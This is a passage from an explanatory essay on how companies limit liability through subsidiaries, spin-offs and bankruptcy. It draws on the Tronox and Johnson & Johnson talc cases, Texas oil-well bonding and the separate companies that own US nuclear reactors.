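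The settlement also did not recover the gains of everyone who had benefited. Kerr-McGee's shareholders had sold to Anadarko eight years earlier, so Anadarko paid for a plan others had devised. LoPucki had made a similar point about promoters who sell a dangerous project before anyone knows whether it will cause harm. A buyer who expects such a lawsuit should offer less, and fraudulent-transfer law deters the sellers only to the extent that it lowers the price they receive.

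### Johnson & Johnson's Texas two-step

Tens of thousands of people have sued Johnson & Johnson, most claiming that its talc-based baby powder caused ovarian cancer. Many say the talc contained asbestos. The company denies this and says its talc does not cause cancer, but it stopped selling the powder in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023.

In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson divided the subsidiary responsible for its talc powder, using a Texas procedure called a divisional merger. Despite the word "merger," the procedure lets one company split into two or more and assign each asset and debt to one of them. One of the resulting companies took the consumer business. The other, LTL Management, took the talc liabilities and some funding arrangements but no operating assets, as Mayer Brown's *Third Circuit Dismisses LTL Mass Tort Bankruptcy* (2023) notes. LTL filed for bankruptcy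 that month. Lawyers call this combination of a divisional merger and a bankruptcy filing a Texas two-step, as Bracewell's *Texas "Two-Step" Forward, Three Steps Back for Mass Tort Debtors* explains.

Bankruptcy stops lawsuits against the company that files. LTL also asked the court to stop talc suits against Johnson & Johnson and its other affiliates, none of which had filed. If this worked, Johnson & Johnson could keep trading, borrowing and paying dividends without a bankruptcy court's supervision while claimants negotiated with LTL. A bankruptcy plan can also bind claimants who vote against it and set up a trust for people who fall ill later, neither of which an ordinary settlement can easily do.

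Johnson & Johnson and its new consumer subsidiary promised in a funding agreement to cover the talc claims against LTL, whereas Kerr-McGee had left Tronox short of money. The American Bankruptcy Institute values the agreement at $61.5 billion. The promise protected the split from challenge as a fraudulent transfer, because talc claimants could still draw on at least as much wealth as before.

The same promise led a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, to order the dismissal of LTL's bankruptcy case in January 2023. Only a company in financial distress can file in good faith, and Ambro (2023), writing for the court in *In re LTL Management LLC*, found that LTL was "highly solvent" and could comfortably pay its liabilities for the foreseeable future. LTL's own lawyer had said that $2 billion was more than the company could reasonably owe. The court compared the funding agreement to "an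 ATM disguised as a contract," a phrase that Reorg (2023) identified as central to the ruling.

A parent using the two-step therefore risks having claimants attack the division as a fraudulent transfer if it gives the new company too little. If it gives the company enough to pay everyone, a court may decide that the company does not need bankruptcy. Ropes & Gray (2023) pointed out that the new company could be ineligible for bankruptcy because its parent or affiliates were funding it. A company might still avoid both problems if it has fair funding but faces claims that threaten to exhaust it. Ambro declined to rule that such a company could never qualify for bankruptcy, and he left open whether a divisional merger designed to shed a product's liabilities was itself contrary to bankruptcy law.

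Johnson & Johnson tried twice more.

| Filed | Company | Proposed payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | LTL | No overall settlement at first | The appeals court ordered dismissal in January 2023, finding no financial distress |
| April 2023 | LTL | $8.9 billion | The New Jersey bankruptcy court dismissed the case, and LTL lost its appeal in July 2024 |
| 2024 | Red River Talc | About $9 billion | A Texas bankruptcy court dismissed the case in March 2025 |

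Feeley and Church (2023) reported that the second plan covered about 60,000 claimants and included a trust for future claims. The third plan failed for different reasons from the first. A special rule for asbestos bankruptcies required at least 75% of the affected claimants to support the plan. According to Lowenstein Sandler, only 70% accepted at first, and the figure rose to 83% after lawyers changed votes they said they were casting for their clients. Judge Christopher Lopez also criticized the voting period as unreasonably short.

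The plan would have released Johnson & Johnson and hundreds of other businesses from talc claims, including shops that had sold the powder. But in 2024 the Supreme Court had ruled, in the case of the opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma, that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot release parties who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Red River argued for an exception because its plan would pay claims in full. Lopez rejected the argument, as Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains. The limit on releases weakens the two-step generally, since a parent gains much less from its subsidiary's bankruptcy if claimants can still sue the parent afterwards.

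### Where the talc litigation stands

Johnson & Johnson did not appeal. It said it would fight the claims in ordinary courts, where it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cancer cases tried in the previous 11 years, and would reverse about $7 billion of what it had reserved for the bankruptcy plan (Johnson & Johnson, 2025). In October 2025, a California jury told it to pay $966 million to the family of one woman. By June 2026, the company had set aside $11 billion for talc claims, according to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026).

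The claimants' scientific case then weakened. In two test cases, their lawyers withdrew the experts who were to testify that talc had caused those particular women's cancers. On July 22, 2026, the federal judge ordered claimants to explain why the court should not dismiss the remaining cases, which numbered about 69,000 according to Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026).

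Five days later, Johnson & Johnson announced a proposed settlement of $5.5 billion for about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims in federal and state courts. Johnson & Johnson (2026) said it would pay no more than $3 billion in 2027 and nothing further before 2028. The settlement depends on law firms representing at least 95% of the remaining claims taking part. It does not cover claims for mesothelioma, a cancer closely linked to asbestos. Johnson & Johnson says it has settled about 95% of the mesothelioma lawsuits, but juries have decided others. Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer* reports one such verdict in Massachusetts.

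Johnson & Johnson handled its own spin-off differently from Kerr-McGee. When it separated its consumer health business as a new company, Kenvue, in 2023, it kept the American and Canadian talc liabilities and agreed to cover any that Kenvue incurred. A company can therefore spin off a business without moving money away from people with claims over its products.

### The companies' case for bankruptcy

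Companies say that bankruptcy treats claimants more equally and settles their claims more quickly than thousands of trials would. Their argument is clearest when a company can't pay everyone in full. Suppose it has $100 million and 200 people each have a valid claim for $1 million. If they sue one at a time, the first 100 get everything and the rest get nothing. A bankruptcy court can pay each person $500,000, or somewhat less if it reserves money for people who fall ill later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief in the LTL case arguing that history and precedent support using bankruptcy for mass claims that threaten a company with insolvency.

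LTL was not in that position, because its backstop was far larger than its own estimate of the claims. Johnson & Johnson could still argue that a trust would be more consistent than trials, because it could pay people with similar illnesses similar amounts. A jury awarded one family $966 million, while most of the ovarian cancer claimants who went to trial got nothing. A trust would also give future claimants a fund of their own. Randi Ellis, the court-appointed representative of future claimants in the Red River case, asked Lopez to reconsider and warned that dismissal would make it harder for people who become ill years later to recover anything. Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that Lopez refused.

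Lopez did not accuse the company of bad faith. Ambro also accepted that Johnson & Johnson might sincerely believe bankruptcy was best for both claimants and itself, but he thought only financial distress could justify taking away claimants' chance to go before a jury. Critics objected that one of the world's most profitable companies was using rules meant for bankrupt businesses.

The claimants may not have gained from winning this argument. The Red River plan offered an average of about $100,000 per claim for roughly 90,000 claims, while the 2026 settlement offers about $72,000 each for 76,000. The comparison is rough, because the plan also had to cover future claims and the payments come at different times. The 2026 figure also reflects the judge's doubts about causation, which had little to do with bankruptcy. But claimants who rejected a plan in the hope of doing better at trial took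 a real risk.

The talc cases are therefore an imperfect example of judgment-proofing. Unlike Kerr-McGee, which put money out of claimants' reach, Johnson & Johnson left plenty to pay the claims through its funding agreement. It was trying to change which court handled the claims and on what terms.

### Dividing before the harm

Both companies divided their businesses after the claims had begun. They had to account for assets that were already available to pay those claims, so a court could compare what claimants could reach before and after the division. A parent that places a new plant in a thinly capitalized company from the start avoids this comparison.

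If the manufacturer with $10 billion had built its plant through a subsidiary with $100 million, the company liable to victims of the leak would again have only $100 million. But there would be no transfer to undo, because the parent's other $9.9 billion would never have belonged to that company. To reach that money, the victims would have to ask a court to pierce the veil, or show that the parent had itself run the plant.

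The subsidiary's later payments to its parent are easier to attack, because a company gets nothing in return for a dividend. But courts judge solvency at the time of the payment, and they usually multiply an uncertain debt by the chance that the company will have to pay it. If the plant has a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident, the discounted liability is $20 million. The subsidiary could pay out $50 million of its $100 million and still appear solvent. If the accident then happened, victims would find half as much money. They could argue that $50 million was too little capital for such a dangerous business, but they would have a much harder case than Tronox's creditors, because Tronox's polluted sites already existed and cost over $160 million a year to clean up.

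Foreseeable claims fall in between. A company that learns its workers have been breathing a carcinogen can expect lawsuits even if nobody is ill yet. If it then gives away its valuable businesses, the timing is evidence of intent, and the likely cost of the lawsuits counts in deciding whether it is insolvent.

The timing of a division also matters for safety. Kerr-McGee's spin-off could not affect precautions at a creosote plant that had already closed, unless managers had expected years earlier to escape the bill by dividing the company later. A company that sets up a subsidiary with few assets before opening a plant has less reason, from the first day, to prevent an accident. Fraudulent transfer law therefore works best against divisions that come too late to affect a company's precautions, and is least effective against those that do affect them.

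### Running out the clock

Creditors also have to act in time. The bankruptcy code's own rule lets a court undo only transfers made in the two years before the filing. That would have covered almost nothing in Tronox's case, since the main transfers took place in 2005 or earlier. The creditors relied instead on Oklahoma law and a federal debt-collection law, which both allow more time. State laws commonly allow about four years, and sometimes more if the debtor concealed a deliberate fraud.

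This made the date of the transfer important. Kerr-McGee maintained that the separation had closed on December 31, 2002, the date it put on the contracts it signed in 2005. Tronox filed for bankruptcy just over six years after that date, but a little over three years after the share sale. If Tronox had survived until 2010, even the share sale would have been more than four years old. Tronox's creditors could have sued before any bankruptcy, but they had little reason to bring an expensive case against Kerr-McGee while Tronox was still paying for clean-ups.

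A parent planning a spin-off therefore has reason to leave the new company enough money to last several years, though not necessarily enough to pay all its debts. Kerr-McGee might have kept the proceeds if it had given Tronox more cash or if pigment prices had held up. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that companies often move assets without court interference, especially if they take years to do it and obtain supporting analyses from independent professionals. Tronox is therefore a poor guide to how often such plans fail. If a spun-off company survives past the time limit, or its creditors settle quietly, no court writes a judgment like the 166-page one in Tronox describing what the parent did.

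The company benefits further when the harm develops slowly. If a manufacturer divides itself in 2026 and the first cancers appear in 2046, the ordinary time limits for challenging the division will have passed before the victims know they have a claim. Evidence also disappears over that time, as do the executives who could explain the division.

Companies whose products contribute to climate change may be in a similar position. In *Spinning Off Carbon*, Hester expects them to use subsidiaries, spin-offs and bankruptcies to limit what they owe for past emissions. Some of the resulting companies might be what Hester calls "carbon zombies," which exist mainly to hold old liabilities and may be unable to pay them. Hester suggests broadening the law on fraudulent transfers and requiring companies to disclose more about climate liabilities when they divide. Other proposals aim to ensure that a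 company taking on such liabilities has enough capital to meet them.

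## Texas oil wells and the requirement to post a bond

Since 2002, Texas has required oil and gas operators to post a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit to renew their annual licence. Like the certificates for tankers, these are meant to provide some money for clean-up even if the company has none. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's introduction to study how bankruptcy protection affects an industry with thousands of small firms.

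### Why an old well suits a company with little to lose

When a well reaches the end of its life and no longer earns anything, the operator must pay to plug it by removing old equipment and sealing the hole at several depths. An unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

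Suppose a well will earn another $40,000 after running costs and then cost $50,000 to plug. A large company that expects to pay for the plugging would lose $10,000 by keeping the well. A small operator that plans to walk away would make $40,000. Selling the well therefore makes the two companies together $50,000 better off, which is the plugging cost they leave to the state.

In an interview for Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, the economist Sarah Armitage explained that a company has reason to walk away once its liabilities exceed the profits it still expects to make. An oil major will plug a bad well to keep its good ones, but a firm with a few nearly exhausted wells loses little by closing. It may not go through formal bankruptcy, and some operators just stop filing reports and disappear. Regulators call a well orphaned when they can't find a solvent operator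 to plug it.

### How ageing wells change hands

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, excluding large mergers and reorganizations within a company. Wells with little revenue left were more likely to change hands, and the buyer was usually smaller than the seller.

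An innocent explanation for this pattern could be that small firms have lower running costs, which let them keep a weak well going after a large company would have closed it. Wells that moved to small firms were more likely to remain in production, although they produced less. But among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

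The new owner's size does not seem to explain all of this. Compared with idle wells that large firms had kept, those that small firms had kept were about four percentage points less likely to be plugged, and those that large firms had transferred to small ones were about nine points less likely. Armitage and colleagues adjusted for age, depth and past production, but sellers may know about problems that are not in the data. Armitage accepts that the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of a transfer.

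Remnant, an operator that arrived in New Mexico in 2015, bought old wells and briefly raised production, but filed for bankruptcy within four years. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Remnant's leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed, a form of asset partitioning. Remnant left behind 401 wells, most of them idle.

### The Texas reform

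Texas introduced a partial bond requirement in 1991. The legislature passed a universal one in June 2001, and it took effect in March 2002. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its licence, in a month assigned by the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas. For a year, Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond with those that did not yet need one, while both groups faced the same oil price.

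The study covers 10,489 operators, most of them small. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, four-fifths had revenue of less than about $1.05 million a year, and a fifth had less than $27,000.

The table shows the percentage of operators already producing before 1997 that left the industry each year. Years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the bond requirement took effect.

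| Operator size | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 8.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Boomhower estimates that the bonds raised the overall exit rate by roughly five to seven percentage points. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such reform, gave an increase of 7.5 points. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small operators with the worst environmental records left altogether.

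Larger firms took over many of their leases, which are sites that may each hold several wells. Among leases run by the smallest three-fifths of operators, 15.6% changed hands during the year of the reform, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For those that Boomhower classed as high quality, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Many of the transfers came in the two months before the operator's deadline. The bonds thus moved wells to larger firms, whereas ageing wells usually pass to smaller ones.

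The smallest 80% of operators also cut their oil and gas output by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect.

### Fewer orphaned wells and violations

After the reform, departing firms orphaned about 0.025 wells for each lease they had operated, down from about 0.08. The total fell from around 16 wells a month to three. When Boomhower gave more weight to firms with more leases, the rate fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of firms. The largest fifth had already orphaned few wells before the reform, and their rate did not clearly change.

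Firms that left in 2002 to avoid buying a bond count in the "before" group. If they abandoned unusually many wells when they left, the improvement would look too large. However, comparing the five years before and after the reform, which gives 2002 less weight, produced almost the same result as comparing three. The state's list also omits wells it had plugged by 2014. The state had more time to plug wells orphaned before the reform, so this omission probably makes the fall in orphaned wells look smaller than it was.

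Violations of the rules on water protection and plugging fell by 25%, and by 33% among the smaller firms. The decline began when the law passed in June 2001, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Operators may have been improving their records to get a better price on their bonds, but another change that summer could also explain the early decline. Boomhower checked the Railroad Commission's other new rules from 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes.

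Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. The operator was often missing from the records, so the decline is weaker evidence about small firms in particular.

Boomhower estimates that each orphaned well does about $120,000 of damage. Plugging accounts for only $8,600 of this, because the state pays for it years later and the estimate discounts future costs. Nearly all the rest is the risk of contaminated groundwater, which Boomhower valued using a survey of what Texans would pay to avoid it. This makes the total very rough, but it suggests that the harm a bond can prevent is much greater than the cost of plugging.

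Only 1,175 of the operators had a recorded connection with another operator, and treating each connected group as one firm barely changed the results. Most of the firms in the study were probably small companies rather than subsidiaries of wealthy ones. A bond works the same way in either case, because the company that issues it only needs to know whether the operator can pay.

### How the price of a bond restores a lost cost

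The company that sells a surety bond, called the surety, will want to charge at least what it expects to lose. If an operator has a 20% chance of leaving a $25,000 bill unpaid, the surety's expected loss is $5,000. An operator that reduces the chance to 4% should be able to get the bond for about $4,000 less. Without the bond, the operator would have no financial reason to reduce that chance, because it would never pay the bill.

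In Texas, sureties consider an operator's finances and its safety record. They have good information because the state records violations and an inspector can check whether a well has been plugged. A surety that pays a claim can usually demand the money back from the operator, which an ordinary insurer cannot do.

Texas operators cannot easily get around the rule by borrowing against their wells, because the state's claim for environmental costs ranks ahead of an insolvent operator's secured lenders. Che and Spier's taxi owner, by contrast, could use a secured loan to put property beyond victims' reach.

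### Firms worth having

A minimum-asset rule can shut out operators whose work is worthwhile, as Shavell's 1986 example of a chemical plant showed. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares such a rule with one that lets operators with too few assets make up the difference with insurance.

Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever precautions people take. A third of those who might take it up would gain 15, and the rest would gain 5. Since the expected harm is 10, only those who would gain 15 should go ahead.

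- **A minimum of 50 in assets.** People who would gain 5 now expect to pay at least 5 in damages, so they have no reason to take part. But the rule also excludes everyone who would gain 15 and owns less than 50.
- **Assets and insurance totalling 100.** Everyone who takes part now bears an expected cost of 10, through premiums or their own liability. The people who would gain 5 stay out, while those who would gain 15 can take part as long as they own at least 10.

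The insurance rule excludes far fewer people who ought to take part, though it can still exclude some, such as a driver who values driving highly but cannot afford the premium. Shavell thought this less of a concern for firms, because a firm can borrow against its future earnings to pay the premium.

The best minimum for an asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Someone who has assets of 99 and could cause harm of 100 already makes nearly the right decisions, so excluding that person does little good and may prevent a worthwhile activity. Shavell also saw little need for either rule when a firm endangers only its own customers, because they can consider the risk when deciding whether to buy. Oil wells, however, can harm people who drink nearby groundwater, whether or not they buy the oil.

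It is unclear how many worthwhile firms the Texas bonds excluded. *Texas Oil and Gas Blanket Bond*, a guide from the bond seller Axcess Surety, puts the usual premium at 1% to 5% of the bond, so a $25,000 bond might cost $250 to $1,250 a year. An operator that no surety would accept might have to deposit the whole $25,000, which was about a year's revenue for the larger firms in the smallest fifth. Some operators may have left because they lacked cash, even though they would have plugged their wells. But most of the departing firms' production moved to other firms. Boomhower found that the production that stopped was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

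### When insurance makes people less careful

Shavell's case for compulsory insurance is strongest when insurers can see how careful their customers are. If someone with $100,000 could cause $1 million of harm, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves them only $100 in expected damages. If they have $500,000 of cover and the insurer bases the premium on how careful they are, the same reduction also lowers their premium by $500.

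If an insurer cannot see how careful its policyholders are, being careful doesn't lower their premiums, and insurance weakens their incentives in two ways. First, it covers part of what they owe. A person who owes $100,000 and has $80,000 of cover pays only $20,000. Second, the premium leaves people who would lose everything anyway with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at stake.

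Even a small insurance premium can remove the incentive to take care. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs 2.49 and reduces the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. For a person with 50 to lose, the precaution reduces expected losses by 2.50, so it is worth taking. After paying a premium of 1, that person has only 49 to lose, and the reduction falls to 2.45, which is less than the precaution costs. A requirement to hold assets of 50 would have left the incentive intact, so an asset requirement can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care.

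These results assume that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* assumes instead that care reduces the size of the harm, and finds that banning judgment-proof people from the activity completely could be best. This fits Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's point about lifeboats and other precautions that only limit the damage.

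### Do the bonds cover the cost?

The Texas bonds are now much too small to pay for plugging wells. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that the legislature has not changed the blanket bond amounts since 1991, and the same amounts were still in the *Blanket Bond* section of the Texas Natural Resources Code in 2026. IEEFA, an energy research institute, found that the average cost of plugging an orphaned well in Texas rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026. The table applies the 2026 cost to operators of different sizes.

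| Number of wells | Blanket bond | Cost of plugging them all | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $56,000 | 45% |
| 10 | $25,000 | $556,000 | 4.5% |
| 99 | $50,000 | $5.5 million | 0.9% |
| 100 | $250,000 | $5.6 million | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | $250,000 | $55.6 million | 0.4% |

The state usually pays more to plug a well than its operator would, partly because it often has poor records of what is in the well. But even if plugging cost half what the state pays, the bond for ten wells would cover only 9% of the cost of plugging them. Texas is not unusual in requiring low bonds. An older comparison, *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds were below the average plugging cost in 11 of 13 states.

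Bonds also covered only part of plugging costs in 2002, yet orphaning fell sharply. One likely reason is that a surety can refuse to bond the worst operators, which keeps them out however small the bond is. That effect may not last, because a surety that can lose at most $25,000 on an operator with ten wells has little reason to look closely at half a million dollars of plugging costs.

The Railroad Commission of Texas counted 10,029 orphaned wells in August 2025, according to its *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report*. By May 2026 there were 12,160, as well as 155,618 inactive wells, according to its *Monthly State-Funded Plugging, Pollution Abatement and Salvage Activities* (2026). Plugging the orphaned wells at $55,629 each would cost about $676 million. The state has added a one-time $100 million to its plugging budget, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Legislature Increases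 Well Plugging Budget as Backlog Grows*. That would pay to plug about 1,800 wells.

A 2025 law, Senate Bill 1150, requires operators to plug wells that have been inactive for 15 years. An operator can get more time by posting a bond for the full estimated cost of plugging the well, according to the Legislative Budget Board. Such a bond is much closer to Shavell's full insurance than the blanket bonds are. But the operators most likely to leave the state to pay for plugging are those who cannot afford it themselves. Nogueras Ramos (2026), in *Texas Railroad Commission to update inactive well rules*, reports that they may also get an extension, until as late as 2042.

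New Mexico's regulators voted in July 2026 to require more financial backing for high-risk wells (Lee, 2026, *Oil industry frets over New Mexico plan to avoid abandoned wells*). Several states are also considering requiring a larger bond whenever a well changes owners. In the earlier example, a buyer that had to deposit the full $50,000 could no longer profit by abandoning the well and would lose $10,000 on it, just as the large company would. A buyer efficient enough to earn $60,000 from the same well would still want it.

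Armitage sees a possible problem with requiring a bond when a well is sold, because small firms pay more for bonds. The higher price is appropriate if it reflects a higher risk of default. But if sureties know too little about small firms to identify the careful ones, the requirement will prevent some useful sales. Armitage leaves open which explanation matters more.

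## US nuclear plants: separate owner companies under a liability cap

American law requires the owners of nuclear reactors to carry insurance, but it also sets a liability cap, a legal maximum on what a defendant must pay for an accident. Some companies still divided under this cap, even though it already protects the parent from the largest claims. By 2004, limited liability companies (LLCs) owned all or part of 31 of the country's 103 operating reactors, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. An LLC protects its owners from its debts as a corporation does, but its profits pass to them without a separate company tax.

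### How the Price-Anderson Act limits liability

In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident might ruin them and they could not buy enough insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits their liability and makes money available to victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover:

- Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance.
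- If an accident does more harm than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds about $15 billion.

Together the layers provide $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge that raises each reactor's share to $165.9 million. The industry can owe no more than that for one accident. If the harm is greater, Congress must decide whether to pay more and where to find the money. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor toward the second layer, so victims could wait over six years to receive all of it.

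Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and enforces these rules. No American accident has reached the second layer. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the law would cap liability for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion.

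The cap greatly reduces what an owner could gain by dividing into separate companies. Suppose a group with $30 billion in assets owns ten reactors, and one of them causes $50 billion of harm. Without a cap, the group could lose everything, so putting that reactor in a separate company might save it nearly $30 billion. Under the Act, the group owes at most $165.9 million for each of its ten reactors, or about $1.7 billion. Putting each reactor in its own company would save the group that full amount only if all ten companies failed to pay.

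The group would owe the same $1.7 billion if the accident happened at a rival's plant, so this part of its liability gives it little extra reason to run its own reactors safely.

### One company for each plant

*Financial Insecurity* (Schlissel, Peterson and Biewald, 2002) describes how separate owner companies spread. The consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics produced the study for the STAR Foundation and the environmental group Riverkeeper, which both criticized the practice. Utilities traditionally owned reactors directly, alongside their power lines and other power stations. From the mid-1990s, many sold their reactors or transferred them to affiliates. By 2002, ten corporations owned all or part of 70 of the 103 reactors, and LLCs owned more than 25.

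Some ownership chains were long. Entergy, a New Orleans power company, owned the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York through four layers of subsidiaries. Entergy Corporation owned Entergy Nuclear Holding Company, which owned Entergy Nuclear Holding Company #3, which owned Entergy Nuclear Investment Company III, which owned Entergy Nuclear IP2, LLC, which owned the reactor. Only two of the companies in Entergy's north-eastern nuclear business had any employees other than officers.

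However, the number of reactors in LLCs overstates how finely the industry had divided itself. In GAO's list, two Exelon companies owned or shared 19 of the 31 reactors, so a claim over one of those reactors could usually reach several others. Only eight of the LLCs owned reactors at a single site, and together they had 11 reactors. Three more reactors, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and two at Millstone in Connecticut, belonged to single-site subsidiaries that were ordinary corporations. Single-site companies therefore had 14 reactors, or about one in seven of all US reactors.

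### Costs the cap does not cover

The cap applies to harm to the public from a nuclear accident. A plant's owner has other large obligations, and owning the plant through a separate company can protect the parent company from some of them.

| Cost | Money available in advance | What the parent might avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public, first layer | $500 million of insurance per site | Nothing |
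| Harm to the public, second layer | None, because owners pay after the accident | Up to $165.9 million per reactor, unless it has guaranteed payment |
| Cleaning up the site after an accident | $1.06 billion of insurance per site | Costs above the insurance |
| Decommissioning | A trust fund | Any shortfall in the fund |
| Loss of the plant | Any property insurance left after the clean-up | Further spending on the plant, but not the loss itself |

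A parent would not usually abandon a profitable reactor to avoid the second layer. If the reactor is worth $1 billion, it makes sense to keep paying $24.7 million a year. The separate company becomes useful to the parent if the reactor is worth less than the remaining payments, or if that reactor had the accident. The NRC has acknowledged that a bankruptcy court might order an insolvent owner not to pay. The law also lets an owner postpone payments that would cause undue hardship, and Schlissel and colleagues expected thinly capitalized companies to use this provision.

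Decommissioning means dismantling a closed reactor and cleaning up its site. Each owner builds up a trust fund for this, but the fund may fall short if the reactor closes early. In 1993, the NRC's staff warned that a subsidiary with no other assets could then fail to pay the rest, and that the NRC might be unable to reach the parent company's money. The staff asked to begin work on new rules, but the commissioners refused. In 1996, the NRC wrote that taxpayers would ultimately pay if an owner could not.

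A long shutdown can also exhaust the funds of an owner with only one plant. An idle reactor earns nothing but still needs staff and maintenance, and the owner cannot freely use the decommissioning fund to pay for them. Schlissel and colleagues counted 14 reactors that had shut for nine months or longer since mid-1995, two of them for 39 months.

A company loses its investment in a ruined reactor whether it owns the reactor directly or through a subsidiary. If it owns the reactor directly, it must also keep the reactor safe with whatever money it has. If a subsidiary owns the reactor, the parent can stop contributing when the subsidiary runs out of money, unless it has promised to keep paying.

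### Who has to guarantee the money?

The NRC requires owners that cannot recover their costs through regulated electricity prices to estimate their operating costs for five years and show where the money will come from. In *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a 2008 review of Entergy's reactors, NRC staff checked whether each plant they assessed could still cover its costs if electricity prices or output fell by 10%. This is a reasonable test of an ordinary bad year, but it doesn't cover a year-long shutdown, when a reactor loses all its output.

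When Schlissel and colleagues wrote, the NRC did not require a parent to guarantee its subsidiary's costs. If a parent offered a guarantee, the NRC made it binding, and it had generally accepted $55 million to $75 million to cover a six-month shutdown. At the same monthly rate, a 39-month shutdown would cost roughly $360 million to $490 million.

The guarantees varied. Constellation promised its plants whatever cash they needed to protect public health and safety. Dominion committed $150 million to its two reactors at Millstone. Exelon appeared to have guarantees for only three of its 19 reactors. Entergy offered Vermont Yankee $70 million through two affiliates that had no physical assets and relied on other Entergy companies for their financial strength. After Vermont officials objected, Entergy Corporation itself guaranteed up to $60 million, something it had not done for any other plant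 it had bought.

GAO found better protection for the second layer of accident payments. American Nuclear Insurers, the group of insurance companies that covers reactors, required every LLC to provide a letter in which its parent or another affiliate with enough assets promised to pay if the LLC did not. The insurers insisted on this because they had agreed to cover up to three missed payments, or $30 million in a year, and then try to recover the money from the owners. Like a surety that bonds an oil well, they could lose money if they accepted a financially weak owner.

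If courts enforce these letters, a parent that signs one gains almost no protection from second-layer payments by using a separate company. The letters therefore address much of the Synapse study's concern about accident payments, but not its concern about decommissioning or long shutdowns. They would be worth less if the affiliate that signed also failed. GAO did not check whether owners or their affiliates could pay, and the insurers' $30 million would fall well short if a large group collapsed, since Entergy's ten reactors alone could have owed about $99 million a year at the time.

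Without a guarantee from the parent company, the NRC would have to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil. In 1997, it settled a case in which it had tried to make a parent contribute to a subsidiary's decommissioning fund, because it saw a "substantial possibility of defeat" at trial.

### Entergy's attempt to spin off its reactors

In November 2007, Entergy announced plans to spin off six reactors into an independent company called Enexus. The reactors sold power on the open market, and each already belonged to its own subsidiary. The spin-off would have separated them from Entergy's other businesses, including the regulated utilities that owned its reactors in the South.

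The Vermont Public Service Board's *Petition of Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC, and Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc* (2010) describes how financially weak the new parent, Enexus, would have been. Enexus would have started with about $4.2 billion of debt, equal to 87.5% of its capital. It expected a credit rating below investment grade, while Entergy and nearly all the other reactor owners whose ratings the board had seen were investment grade. It would also have depended on six reactors for its income and needed to refinance most of its debt within several years.

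Enexus's lenders would have had claims on every plant. The subsidiary that owned Vermont Yankee, like the other plant subsidiaries, would have guaranteed up to $4 billion of Enexus's unsecured bonds and pledged its property to secure other loans. If trouble at one reactor had made Enexus default, its lenders could have pursued the companies that owned the other five, but someone with a claim against only one plant company could not have.

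Entergy argued that Enexus would have strong cash flow and that the new support for Vermont Yankee was better than the old. Two Vermont utilities agreed that it was slightly better. Electricity Forum's *Entergy pushes to get spinoff of reactors done* reports that federal energy, nuclear and tax authorities all approved the spin-off. State regulators, however, had to consider more than whether each plant could pay its bills for five years.

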